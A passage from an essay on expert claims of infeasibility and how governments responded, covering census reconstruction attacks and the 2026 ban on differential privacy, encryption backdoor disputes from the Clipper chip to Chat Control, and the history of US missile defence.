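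A few federal agencies paid for most American work on machine translation, so one report could nearly end it. Companies now pay for most of the development of advanced AI, and they would hardly slow down if a research council withdrew its grants. In all these cases, the funders who acted cut work toward the goal that experts had called unreachable, so a finding that AI cannot be controlled would most threaten the funding for research on controlling it.

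## A theorem that changed the United States census, and the order that reversed it

The United States Census Bureau fits the four-step argument better than the research funders of the 1960s did. In 2003 two computer scientists, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, proved that publishing too many statistics from a confidential database too accurately lets outsiders reconstruct most of the records. The Bureau tested the idea on its 2010 figures and then changed how it protected the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the new method.

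### How published totals give away the records

Dinur and Nissim imagined a database that holds one confidential yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people, such as whether each person is a citizen. An outsider can ask how many people in any group have a "yes", and every answer comes within some error *E* of the truth. The outsider can then recover the records like this:

1. Go through every possible list of *n* yeses and noes until one fits all the answers to within *E*. Such a list must exist, because the true one fits.
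2. Suppose that this list is wrong about more than 4*E* people. Then more than 2*E* of its mistakes go the same way, either "yes" for "no" or "no" for "yes".
3. Consider the group that contains only those people. They are all "yes" in one list and all "no" in the other, so the two counts for this group differ by more than 2*E*.
4. But each count is within *E* of the same answer, so the counts can differ by at most 2*E*. This is a contradiction, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

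If the database covers 1,000 people and every answer is accurate to within 5, the outsider gets at least 980 of them right.

Nobody could carry out this search in practice, because the number of possible groups and lists is astronomical. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that an ordinary computer can recover almost every record from answers about roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups, as long as the errors stay well below the square root of *n* (about 32 for 1,000 people). The data holder can prevent this only by answering fewer questions or answering less accurately.

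A small example shows how harmless totals combine. Cynthia Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, a 2026 blog post that six other researchers co-signed, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau can't publish the number of employees at any single firm, so it publishes only totals that cover two firms. Suppose that the true numbers are these:

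| | Brewery | Bottling company | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| County total | 32 | 12 | |

An outsider who sees only the totals knows that the North Bend brewery has between 5 and 17 employees. Then the Bureau publishes one more total, for firms with publicly traded shares. The only two are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company, which together employ 19 people.

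No single total shows how many employees any one firm has, but the outsider can work out all four numbers by combining totals. Adding the brewing total to this new total gives 32 + 19 = 51, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 27 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The North Bend bottler then has 17 − 12 = 5, the South Bend brewery has 32 − 12 = 20, and the South Bend bottler has 27 − 20 = 7.

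Now suppose the Bureau had added a small random number to each total, publishing 25 for South Bend, 33 for brewing and 20 for the publicly traded firms. The same calculation would give 14, and the outsider could not tell how far off it was.

### The Bureau attacks its own census

Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers questions about arbitrary groups, whereas a statistical agency publishes a fixed set of tables. The Bureau therefore had to find out whether its tables were detailed enough for the attack to work. For 2010 it had published at least 7.7 billion statistics on 309 million people, or about 25 per person. Its main protection was swapping, which exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households nearby.

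John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the theorem the "death knell" for traditional ways of publishing detailed data. His team treated some of the 2010 tables as a huge set of equations and had computers find individual records that satisfied them. Each reconstructed record gave a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46 per cent of the records matched a real one exactly, and 71 per cent matched if the age could be wrong by a year.

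The reconstructed records had no names, so the team searched commercial databases for people of the same age and sex on the same block. This produced 138 million apparent identifications. The team checked them against the confidential census and found that 52 million were right, or 17 per cent of the population. An outsider could not have made that check, and would have been wrong about most of the names.

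In a fuller analysis published in 2023, Abowd and colleagues found that in 70 per cent of census blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the tables once ages were grouped as the Bureau had grouped them. An outsider could therefore verify those records without seeing the confidential file. They also looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most people on their block, since guessing the majority always fails for them. Within the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy.

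### From a theorem to a duty

Title 13 of the United States Code, rather than the theorem itself, obliged the Census Bureau to act. The law makes it a crime for the Bureau's staff to publish anything "whereby the data furnished by any particular" person or business "can be identified". Once the Bureau's own researchers had shown that outsiders could identify people, carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. A proof that nobody can guarantee control of an AI system would likewise oblige people to act only where a law already required that guarantee.

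Abowd also had the bureaucratic power that Haas thinks experts need. He held a senior post in the agency that had to act, and he could test the theorem against the confidential file. And he could offer a replacement.

The replacement was differential privacy, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith had defined in 2006. It limits how much one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that turns a database into published figures with some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible publications,

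Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so an outsider learns very little about that person from the result. A standard way to achieve this for a single count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, here about 10 people. The noise is the same size whether the true count is 50 or 5 million, so it hardly matters for a state but can be larger than the true count for a block. The losses from separate tables add up, so the agency must set a total for everything it publishes and divide it among the tables.

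Ted, a privacy researcher who blogs under that name, explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several methods. It chose differential privacy because it kept the most useful data among those that stopped the attack, not because its mathematics was elegant. The Bureau also set ε very high, at 17.14 for the 2020 figures on people that states use to draw voting districts. This guarantees only that one person's record makes an outcome no more than e^17.14, or about 28 million, times likelier, which is almost worthless by itself. But the Bureau divided the 17.14 among many statistics, so each one still contained noise, and the case for the method rested on tests in which attacks failed.

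### The demographers' objections

Many demographers and social scientists opposed the change. Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota, whose centre distributes census data to researchers, objected that nobody outside the Bureau had ever been caught identifying a person from published census tables. The Bureau had treated the tables as safe for fifty years, and he thought it was now reading the law far more strictly.

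The Bureau replied that anyone who had identified people would have no reason to announce it. The law also forbids publications from which people *can* be identified, whether or not anyone has been. Ted calls it an open secret that political operatives reconstructed census records to draw favourable districts, but he gives no documented case. The demographers were right about the record of actual harm, but they had a weaker answer to the wording of the statute.

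Ruggles and his colleague David Van Riper also argued that the Bureau's match rate lacked a baseline, and compared its experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. On a block with many residents, a made-up person of random age and sex will often match somebody. When they simulated such people and gave each one the most common race and ethnicity on the block, 41 per cent matched a real resident on every characteristic, compared with 46 per cent in the Bureau's reconstruction.

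This was a good criticism of the figures the Bureau first announced. But the comparison somewhat favored guessing, because several guesses could match the same resident, whereas the Bureau paired each reconstructed record with a different person. The 2023 analysis is a better answer, since guessing the majority race cannot reveal the race of anyone outside the majority. Other computer scientists, including Dwork, showed that year that an attacker can also rank reconstructed records by how likely they are to be right, and that the top-ranked records beat a statistical baseline.

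The third complaint was that the data got worse. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard analysed test data that the Bureau released in April 2021, and found that the new method tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. Noise can also make small counts hard to interpret. A commenter on Dwork's post noticed that the 2020 census lists 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village populated almost entirely by Hasidic Jews, and complained that nobody can tell whether those residents exist, somebody filled in a form wrongly, or the number is noise.

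The Bureau did not deny the loss of accuracy. It raised ε from 10.3 in the April test to 17.14 in the final data, and advised people to combine blocks into larger areas, where random errors largely cancel. It also noted that swapping had distorted the earlier censuses, although users had rarely noticed because the Bureau kept the details secret. Ted agrees that the 2020 numbers were less accurate than the 2010 numbers, and adds that the errors had become impossible to ignore.

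The objections had some effect. TimesDaily's *Census Bureau tables controversial privacy tool for survey* reports that, after researchers and demographers protested, the Bureau shelved a plan to use the new method by 2025 in the American Community Survey (ACS), its most detailed survey of Americans.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting figures, and 16 other states filed a brief in support, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. A federal court refused to block the method in June, and the Bureau released the figures in August. Alabama then dropped the case, so no court made a final ruling on whether the reconstruction experiment justified the noise.

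In September 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued to have the 2020 census results thrown out. It claimed the noise had moved seats in Congress towards states run by Democrats, but the Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets. The court dismissed the case because the time limit had passed. Another court dismissed a new version in 2026, and the group asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

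### Order 216-26

The reversal came from inside the government. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), formally Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, and ranks three kinds of protection:

- *Coarsening*, the preferred method, means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges.
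- *Suppression* means withholding certain values. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, if a law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product.
- *Noise infusion* means adding random values to some entries in a dataset. It "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order also rules out any reading that conflicts with the law. Title 13 therefore still applies in full, and the directors of both agencies have to evaluate the laws that cover each product before publishing it.

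The department's spokesperson, quoted in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not answer a request for examples. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, also refers to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters argue that the older methods are more transparent and easier to understand. This argument has some merit, since readers who see "20 to 24" know what the Bureau has withheld but cannot tell whether to believe a figure like the "17" in Kiryas Joel.

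But a department that wanted more accurate figures could have kept the noise and reduced it. Jacob Oertel, another commenter on Dwork's post, proposed testing the motives of the critics of noise by offering them a much higher ε, which means less noise, along with published code and exact figures wherever the Constitution requires them, and seeing whether they accept. The order bans even the smallest amount of noise. The Bureau interprets the ban to include swapping and artificial records, so it also rules out the method that protected the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010.

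Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) called the order apparently unprecedented because it overrode the agencies' technical judgement and took effect at once without public comment. The Bureau maintains that it gave technical guidance. Dwork and her co-signers, who include Abowd and Smith, wrote that political interest, not scientific merit, was behind the order. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reported that even some critics of the 2020 method were alarmed.

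Opponents often point to the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the president's budget director. It had complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The complaint is evidence of what one influential group wanted, but it does not prove that the department had the same aim, and Bureau officials have denied any political objective. Still, Title 13 forbids revealing individual answers, so the think tank was objecting to much of what the law requires the Bureau to do.

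### What happened to the data

In early August, senior Bureau officials took questions at the largest annual meeting of American statisticians and conceded that the Bureau could no longer publish some data it had always released. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports their answers from audience members' notes.

The ACS was affected first. It covers subjects such as income, commuting and education, and planners use it to decide where to put roads and school places. On 4 August the Bureau announced that it had no release date for the 2025 figures, and it explained on its updates page that it was looking for solutions that complied with the order (Census Bureau, 2026). A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to the Commerce Secretary blaming the delay on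 the ban. Signatories included the American Statistical Association and IPUMS, the data project that Ruggles built and one of the main centres of opposition to differential privacy.

The one-year ACS figures came out on 29 October, about six weeks late. Their release does not show that coarsening alone can protect the survey, because the Bureau still lets staff use internal files that already contain noise, provided they add no more, and has given itself until 2029 to convert the survey fully.

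The next set of figures combines five years of answers and covers much smaller areas. It normally appears in December, but the Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working towards January 2027. The previous edition also came out in January, so the order may not be the only cause of the delay. The survey's long-serving head, Donna Daily, left on 13 November. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports conflicting accounts of why she left, some involving clashes with political appointees over the order.

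The ban will affect other products to different degrees. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression, so they will hardly change. The Bureau is looking for a new way to protect County Business Patterns, the real series behind the brewery example. Employment figures that draw on state records can keep their noise for now, because the Bureau's agreements with some states require it. The Association of Public Data Users expects rural areas to lose the most, and notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants.

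On 19 August the department also revised its scientific integrity policy. The old version banned officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes, and NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new version omits this language. The department could easily change the rules that gave its scientists some independence, which matters to anyone who hopes that a theorem will bind a government.

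### The trade-off that remains

The order could remove noise from the Bureau's methods, but it could not change the theorem. Of the four responses to an impossibility result, the Bureau had chosen to drop a requirement, namely that published figures be exact. It still has to give something up:

| What the Bureau publishes | What it gives up | Position after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Exact totals for many small groups | Confidentiality | Title 13 forbids it |
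| The same totals with random noise | Exact figures | Banned |
| The same totals, rounded | Exact figures | Allowed |
| Exact totals for fewer, larger groups | Local detail | Allowed |
| Nothing about the smallest groups | Those figures altogether | Allowed as a last resort |

Dwork and her co-signers go too far when they write that coarsening can't be fixed. In their example, the Bureau groups firms together but publishes exact totals. If the Bureau also rounded the brewery totals to the nearest five, it would publish 25 for South Bend, 30 for brewing and 20 for the publicly traded firms. An outsider could then conclude only that the North Bend brewery has between 10 and 15 employees.

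But rounding works here because it makes the figures less accurate, just as noise does. Dinur and Nissim's proof applies to errors of any kind, random or not. If the Bureau publishes more rounded tables about the same firms, outsiders can narrow the range again, so the Bureau has to round more heavily or publish less.

Rounding can also do more damage than noise. If a town had 100 blocks with two residents each, rounding to the nearest five would give every block a population of zero, and adding up the blocks would give zero for the whole town. Random errors would mostly cancel out. The Bureau could avoid the problem by publishing the town's total separately, but this would give outsiders another equation.

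Ted suspects that the people who wrote the order found the trade-off annoying and blamed the method that had made it visible. Under swapping, few users knew how much privacy they were getting or how much accuracy they had lost. Differential privacy put a number on the privacy and let researchers estimate the lost accuracy, which gave its opponents something definite to attack.

According to Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau's Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, draft documents show the Bureau planning to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, on the ground that a government might use the answers against minorities. The Association of Public Data Users writes that the noise ban is being used to justify removing such questions. Civil rights groups object that without the answers, people will find it much harder to prove that a voting map discriminates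 against them.

The Bureau plans to publish sample data for 2030 in mid-2027, so that users can comment on the new protections. Abowd expects most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. A new president could revoke the order before the count, but by the time one takes office in January 2029, the Bureau will have spent more than two years designing a census without noise.

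## Governments that wanted what experts called unworkable: encryption access and missile defence

The Census Bureau's scientists had a theorem, and a law obliged the Bureau to take it seriously. Cryptographers who oppose police access to encrypted messages and physicists who oppose national missile defence have no such theorem. Both groups gave governments their judgement that what the governments badly wanted was infeasible, so officials could always answer that somebody cleverer or better funded might manage it.

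### Why cryptographers object to a key for the police

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in the conversation have the keys. The company that carries the messages can't read them, so it can't give their contents to the police, even with a warrant. Governments have therefore asked companies to build in a way for the police to read messages while still keeping everyone else out.

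Part of the cryptographers' objection is simple logic. Decryption is a calculation that gives the same answer to everyone who has the key, and no calculation can check whether that person also has a warrant, so only locks, staff and procedures can reserve a spare key for the police. By definition, a service with a spare key no longer offers end-to-end encryption. Many apps also delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks into a phone today can't unscramble last month's messages. They can't do this if they have to keep a copy of each key for the police.

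Someone might still be able to guard a spare key well. Apple already guards the keys that authenticate its software updates, which a thief could use to do enormous damage. If two agencies each held half of a master key, and each half had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of both leaking in the same year would be 1 in 10,000.

Here the cryptographers rely on engineering experience. The leaks would probably not be independent, because the same foreign spies would attack both agencies, and the police would have to bring the halves together whenever they used them. Many requests would be urgent, so many people would need access. Systems built for lawful interception have also let in intruders. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used the interception software in Vodafone Greece's network to eavesdrop on about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American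 officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. These cases are good evidence that police access is dangerous to build, but they can't rule out a better design.

### From the Clipper chip to *Keys Under Doormats*

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a data field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the field and listen. The receiving chip would not work unless the field had a valid checksum, a short number used to detect tampering.

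The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. The call would then go through with strong encryption, but the field would be useless to the police. A longer checksum would have fixed this flaw, so Blaze had shown that some of the world's best codemakers could get escrow wrong, but not that it was unworkable.

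Hardly anyone bought Clipper telephones. The administration turned to "key recovery", in which private firms could hold the spare keys, and offered looser export rules to companies that promised to adopt it. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) examined the government's requirements, which included secret access within two hours at any time of day. The eleven cryptographers and computer scientists judged that building such a system securely on this scale was far beyond the field's experience, though they did not claim that nobody could build one. The press release, which circulated on a mailing list as *The Risks of Key Recovery* (1997), called the plan "Risky and Impractical".

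The government gave up the plan, and in January 2000 it relaxed most of the export controls. The cryptographers had powerful allies in American software companies, which were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell strong encryption. The two groups' influence is hard to separate, though a warning from leading specialists must have helped the legislators who already disliked the plan.

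The FBI reopened the question in 2014, after Apple began encrypting iPhones so that the company itself could not unlock them. The eleven experts and four others replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), arguing that providing government access securely had become harder since 1997. Services would have to stop deleting old keys, the extra code would introduce new flaws, and any store of keys would attract attackers. A company that gave the US government access would also have to decide how to respond if China demanded the same. The group asked officials for a concrete technical proposal, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted access. In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek a law requiring access.

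In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, outlined something close to a proposal, in which a company would secretly add the police to a conversation as an extra participant. The cipher would stay intact, but the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the chat, and a hacker or a hostile government might use the same mechanism. Critics could no longer say that nobody knew how to give the police access, so they had to argue that doing so would cause unacceptable harm.

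### Britain takes the power before the technology exists

In 2017 the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, responded to cryptographers' objections by saying that the laws of mathematics were "very commendable" but the only law that applied in Australia was the law of Australia. The Act that Australia passed the following year lets the government make companies help it access encrypted communications, but it accommodates the experts' objection by forbidding the government to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption.

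Britain did something similar in section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find terrorism or child abuse material. In private messages, the power covers only child abuse material. Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology, according to its annual report on these powers (Ofcom, 2026).

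A service that wanted to keep its encryption would have to check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. Software on the phone could compare each picture with a list of known abuse images and report any match. This leaves the encryption intact, but it searches the user's messages on someone else's behalf, and whoever controls the list decides what the software searches for.

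WhatsApp and Signal said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible and a sufficiently accurate technology existed. Newspapers reported a retreat, while ministers insisted that nothing had changed. Both were partly right, because the government had conceded that no suitable technology existed yet but had left the power in the bill.

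Because illegal images are rare, even a detector that is right about most pictures can flag far more harmless ones than illegal ones. Suppose people send a billion pictures and one in a million is illegal. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand will find 900 abuse images, but it will also put the senders of about a million harmless pictures under suspicion. Software that looks for copies of known images can do much better, but software designed to recognise new images or grooming tends to make more mistakes.

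Ofcom published its advice on accuracy standards in May 2026. According to its implementation plan (Ofcom, 2023, updated July 2026), the secretary of state must still approve the standards, and then somebody must set up a process to accredit products. Before Ofcom can serve a notice on a company, it must also obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

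The cryptographers' main objection comes up only at the end of this process. Campaigners asked Ofcom to include the risks to end-to-end encryption in accreditation. Ofcom replied in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) that it would expect to consider those risks when deciding whether to issue a notice. A scanner could therefore be accredited for its accuracy before anyone had shown that it was safe in an encrypted app. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that the notices would effectively end encrypted messaging in Britain.

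### The notices to Apple

The British government can also act under an older law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice. The notice may require the company to remove protection it has applied to its customers' data. The home secretary must consider whether compliance is technically feasible, and a judicial commissioner must approve the decision. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal* explains the procedure and the dispute that followed.

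In late 2024 the British government reportedly sent Apple a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so only the user can read them. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. After objections from Washington, the government withdrew its first demand, which would also have affected Americans, and issued another covering only British users. Apple challenged the new notice in 2026 (Singh, *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*).

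Officials refused for more than a year to confirm that any notice existed. In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that they had to do so. The ruling did not cancel the notice, and a final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. But it keeps keys for ordinary iCloud backups and can decrypt them in response to a valid legal request. British customers who cannot switch on the stronger protection have to use these backups. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* notes that iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted. For backups, however, Apple gave up the stronger protection instead of building what cryptographers call unworkable, and the authorities have gained much of the access they wanted.

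### Europe gives up on scanning encrypted messages

The European Commission proposed in May 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for child sexual abuse material and grooming. Opponents called the plan "Chat Control", and hundreds of cryptographers and security researchers signed open letters against it. In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would exempt end-to-end encrypted messages.

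The member states could not agree. On 30 October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the Danes acknowledged persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology. They also lacked a majority, because Germany had come out against the plan earlier that month. The experts had raised two of these three concerns, but many opponents would have objected to mass surveillance even if the scanners had been perfect.

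A temporary law that let companies voluntarily scan messages lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament had refused by one vote to extend it. In July more members voted to reject a revived version than to keep it, but they fell short of the absolute majority of 361 needed to reject it. Parliament then excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the law, as IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* reports. The new rules run until April 2028 and, unlike the old ones, do not allow client-side scanning, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

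Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. In June, Meister (2026) published leaked documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that showed provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content. The exclusion still stood on 1 December, when *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) described the remaining disputes. One was whether companies may search unencrypted messages for new images and grooming as well as for known images. Parliament also insisted that scanning target particular people and have a judge's approval. The Commission and the national governments disagreed, and Rudl (2026) reported talk of bypassing Parliament's negotiating team in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

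### Why decoys cost less than interceptors

The physicists' case against missile defence is older and rests mainly on cost. In September 1967 the American government announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors that would protect cities from a small Chinese attack. The following March, Hans Bethe, who had helped show that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* why they expected Sentinel to fail.

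A long-range missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. With no air to slow them down, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so an attacker can release decoy balloons and hide the warhead inside another, forcing the defender to shoot at everything. If the defender waits until the objects re-enter the atmosphere, the decoys slow down first and can be told apart from the warhead, but by then an interceptor has only seconds to act and can protect only a small area. The attacker can also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to blind the radars.

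In this invented example, a missile with one warhead costs $50 million, a decoy $1 million, an extra warhead $10 million and an interceptor $20 million. The defender fires two interceptors at every object that might be a warhead.

| Attack | Attacker pays | Objects to shoot at | Defender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | 50 | 1 | 40 |
| One warhead and nine decoys | 59 | 10 | 400 |
| The same, when sensors can dismiss eight of the decoys | 59 | 2 | 80 |
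| Three warheads | 70 | 3 | 120 |

Defending against a missile without decoys costs less than the attack. But if the attacker spends another 9 on decoys, the defender must spend another 360. Good sensors help a great deal, and a defender who could reliably identify every decoy would need to spend only 40 in total. The conclusion therefore depends on sensor performance and costs, both of which new technology could change.

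The defender also needs to be almost perfect when each warhead can destroy a city. If an interceptor hits four times out of five, two independent shots at each warhead let 4 per cent through. The chance of stopping all of a hundred warheads is 0.96^100, or about 1.7 per cent. A defender who only wants to save some missile silos can tolerate far more failures, so a more modest system may be possible under the same physics.

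### How much the argument contributed to the ABM Treaty

In 1969 President Nixon chose the more modest aim and turned Sentinel into Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. That August a Senate amendment to stop it failed on a tied vote. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. They cut this to one site in 1974. The Americans built theirs in North Dakota and shut it down within months of completing it.

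The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave scientists much of the credit in a 1992 study. By the early 1960s, he wrote, strategists and scientists at American universities, the RAND Corporation and the president's science advisory committee had worked out a theory of arms control. They argued that if one side tried to defend its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, and both would end up less safe. Members of the group took jobs under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and persuaded the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. They also explained the theory to Soviet scientists at private meetings. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when McNamara put it to him in 1967, but within five years his government had agreed to a treaty that reflected it.

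The historian James Cameron is more sceptical in *The Double Game*, arguing that Nixon never accepted the theory. Nixon wanted American superiority and a missile defence, but Congress was turning against military spending during the Vietnam War. He expected to lose the system anyway, so he traded it for limits on Soviet weapons. Much of the public opposition also had little to do with whether the interceptors would work. People in the suburbs of Chicago, Boston and Seattle had objected to nuclear weapons near their homes.

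Soviet leaders were also motivated by fear that the Americans would win a race in defensive technology. Anyone who fully accepted Garwin and Bethe's argument would have had less reason to worry.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Nixon was short of votes partly because eminent scientists had testified against the system, and in an evenly split Senate even a modest influence can matter. Expert judgement probably helped weaken the programme at home and gave negotiators a rationale for the treaty, but it doesn't explain why either leader signed.

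### Reagan's shield and the software nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel advising the programme on computing and resigned in June 1985. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, because its designers would not know in advance what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like and could not test it realistically without a nuclear war. The battle would also be over before anyone could correct a mistake. He did not think artificial intelligence, automatic programming or mathematical verification would solve the problem.

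His argument depends on a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can assume that it will hold 15. A program that works for inputs 10 and 20 may still fail at 15, so testers can't assume that it works for values between the ones they tested. They also can't test every case. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^50 possible paths, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

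Supporters replied that the telephone network was also huge and still worked reliably. Parnas answered that its engineers, unlike the shield's, could improve it through daily use. The panel Parnas had left concluded at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers let groups of weapons fight with little central coordination. This design answered part of his objection, since smaller programs are easier to test, but it offered no realistic way to test the whole system. Parnas had made a strong case that nobody could know beforehand whether the shield would work, but he had not shown that it would fail.

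Other scientists refused to take part. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drafted a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money, and by May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed it, including more than half the professors in the twenty top-ranked physics departments. The pledge combined a technical claim, that the system could not protect the population, with a warning that it would speed up the arms race. The signatures showed how widely physicists opposed the programme, but SDI still received more research proposals than it could fund, and most of the money went to weapons laboratories and contractors.

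The American Physical Society was more cautious. In 1987 its panel on laser and particle-beam weapons, which included weapons scientists and had access to classified information, found that most of the important components needed to improve by factors of a hundred or more. The panel estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to determine whether such weapons might be effective. It left open whether they might eventually work, but its findings undermined any plan to deploy them soon.

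The government had meanwhile adopted a version of Garwin and Bethe's test. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. The government also lowered its goals. By 1987 the Pentagon was planning a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. In 1991, with the Cold War over, President George H. W. Bush changed the aim to stopping up to 200 warheads.

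The administration had planned to spend $26 billion in the first five years, and Congress provided roughly $15 billion. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) puts the total at $30 billion by the time the Clinton administration ended the project in 1993. The Soviet collapse and the budget deficit would probably have reduced the programme anyway. The experts' clearest effect was to make the original aim hard to defend in Congress, but the research continued under another name.

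### Out of the treaty and into Golden Dome

In September 2000 President Clinton put off deciding whether to deploy a smaller defence, saying he didn't have enough confidence in the technology. In December 2001 President George W. Bush, who wanted protection from countries such as North Korea, gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The military activated its ground-based system in 2004, before completing realistic tests. The system now has 44 interceptors. An attack of even moderate scale would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, which favours a better defence.

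The American Physical Society returned to the subject in early 2025. Its panel considered only a small attack by North Korea and still expected many of the hard problems, including decoys, to remain unsolved for at least fifteen years. By then President Trump had ordered a far larger system, later called Golden Dome, to defend the country against Russia and China as well. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready within three years.

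Golden Dome's most expensive part would be thousands of interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release decoys. This avoids the problem that Garwin and Bethe described, but the engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by. Satellites in low orbits keep moving, and at any moment nearly all of them are far from the launch site.

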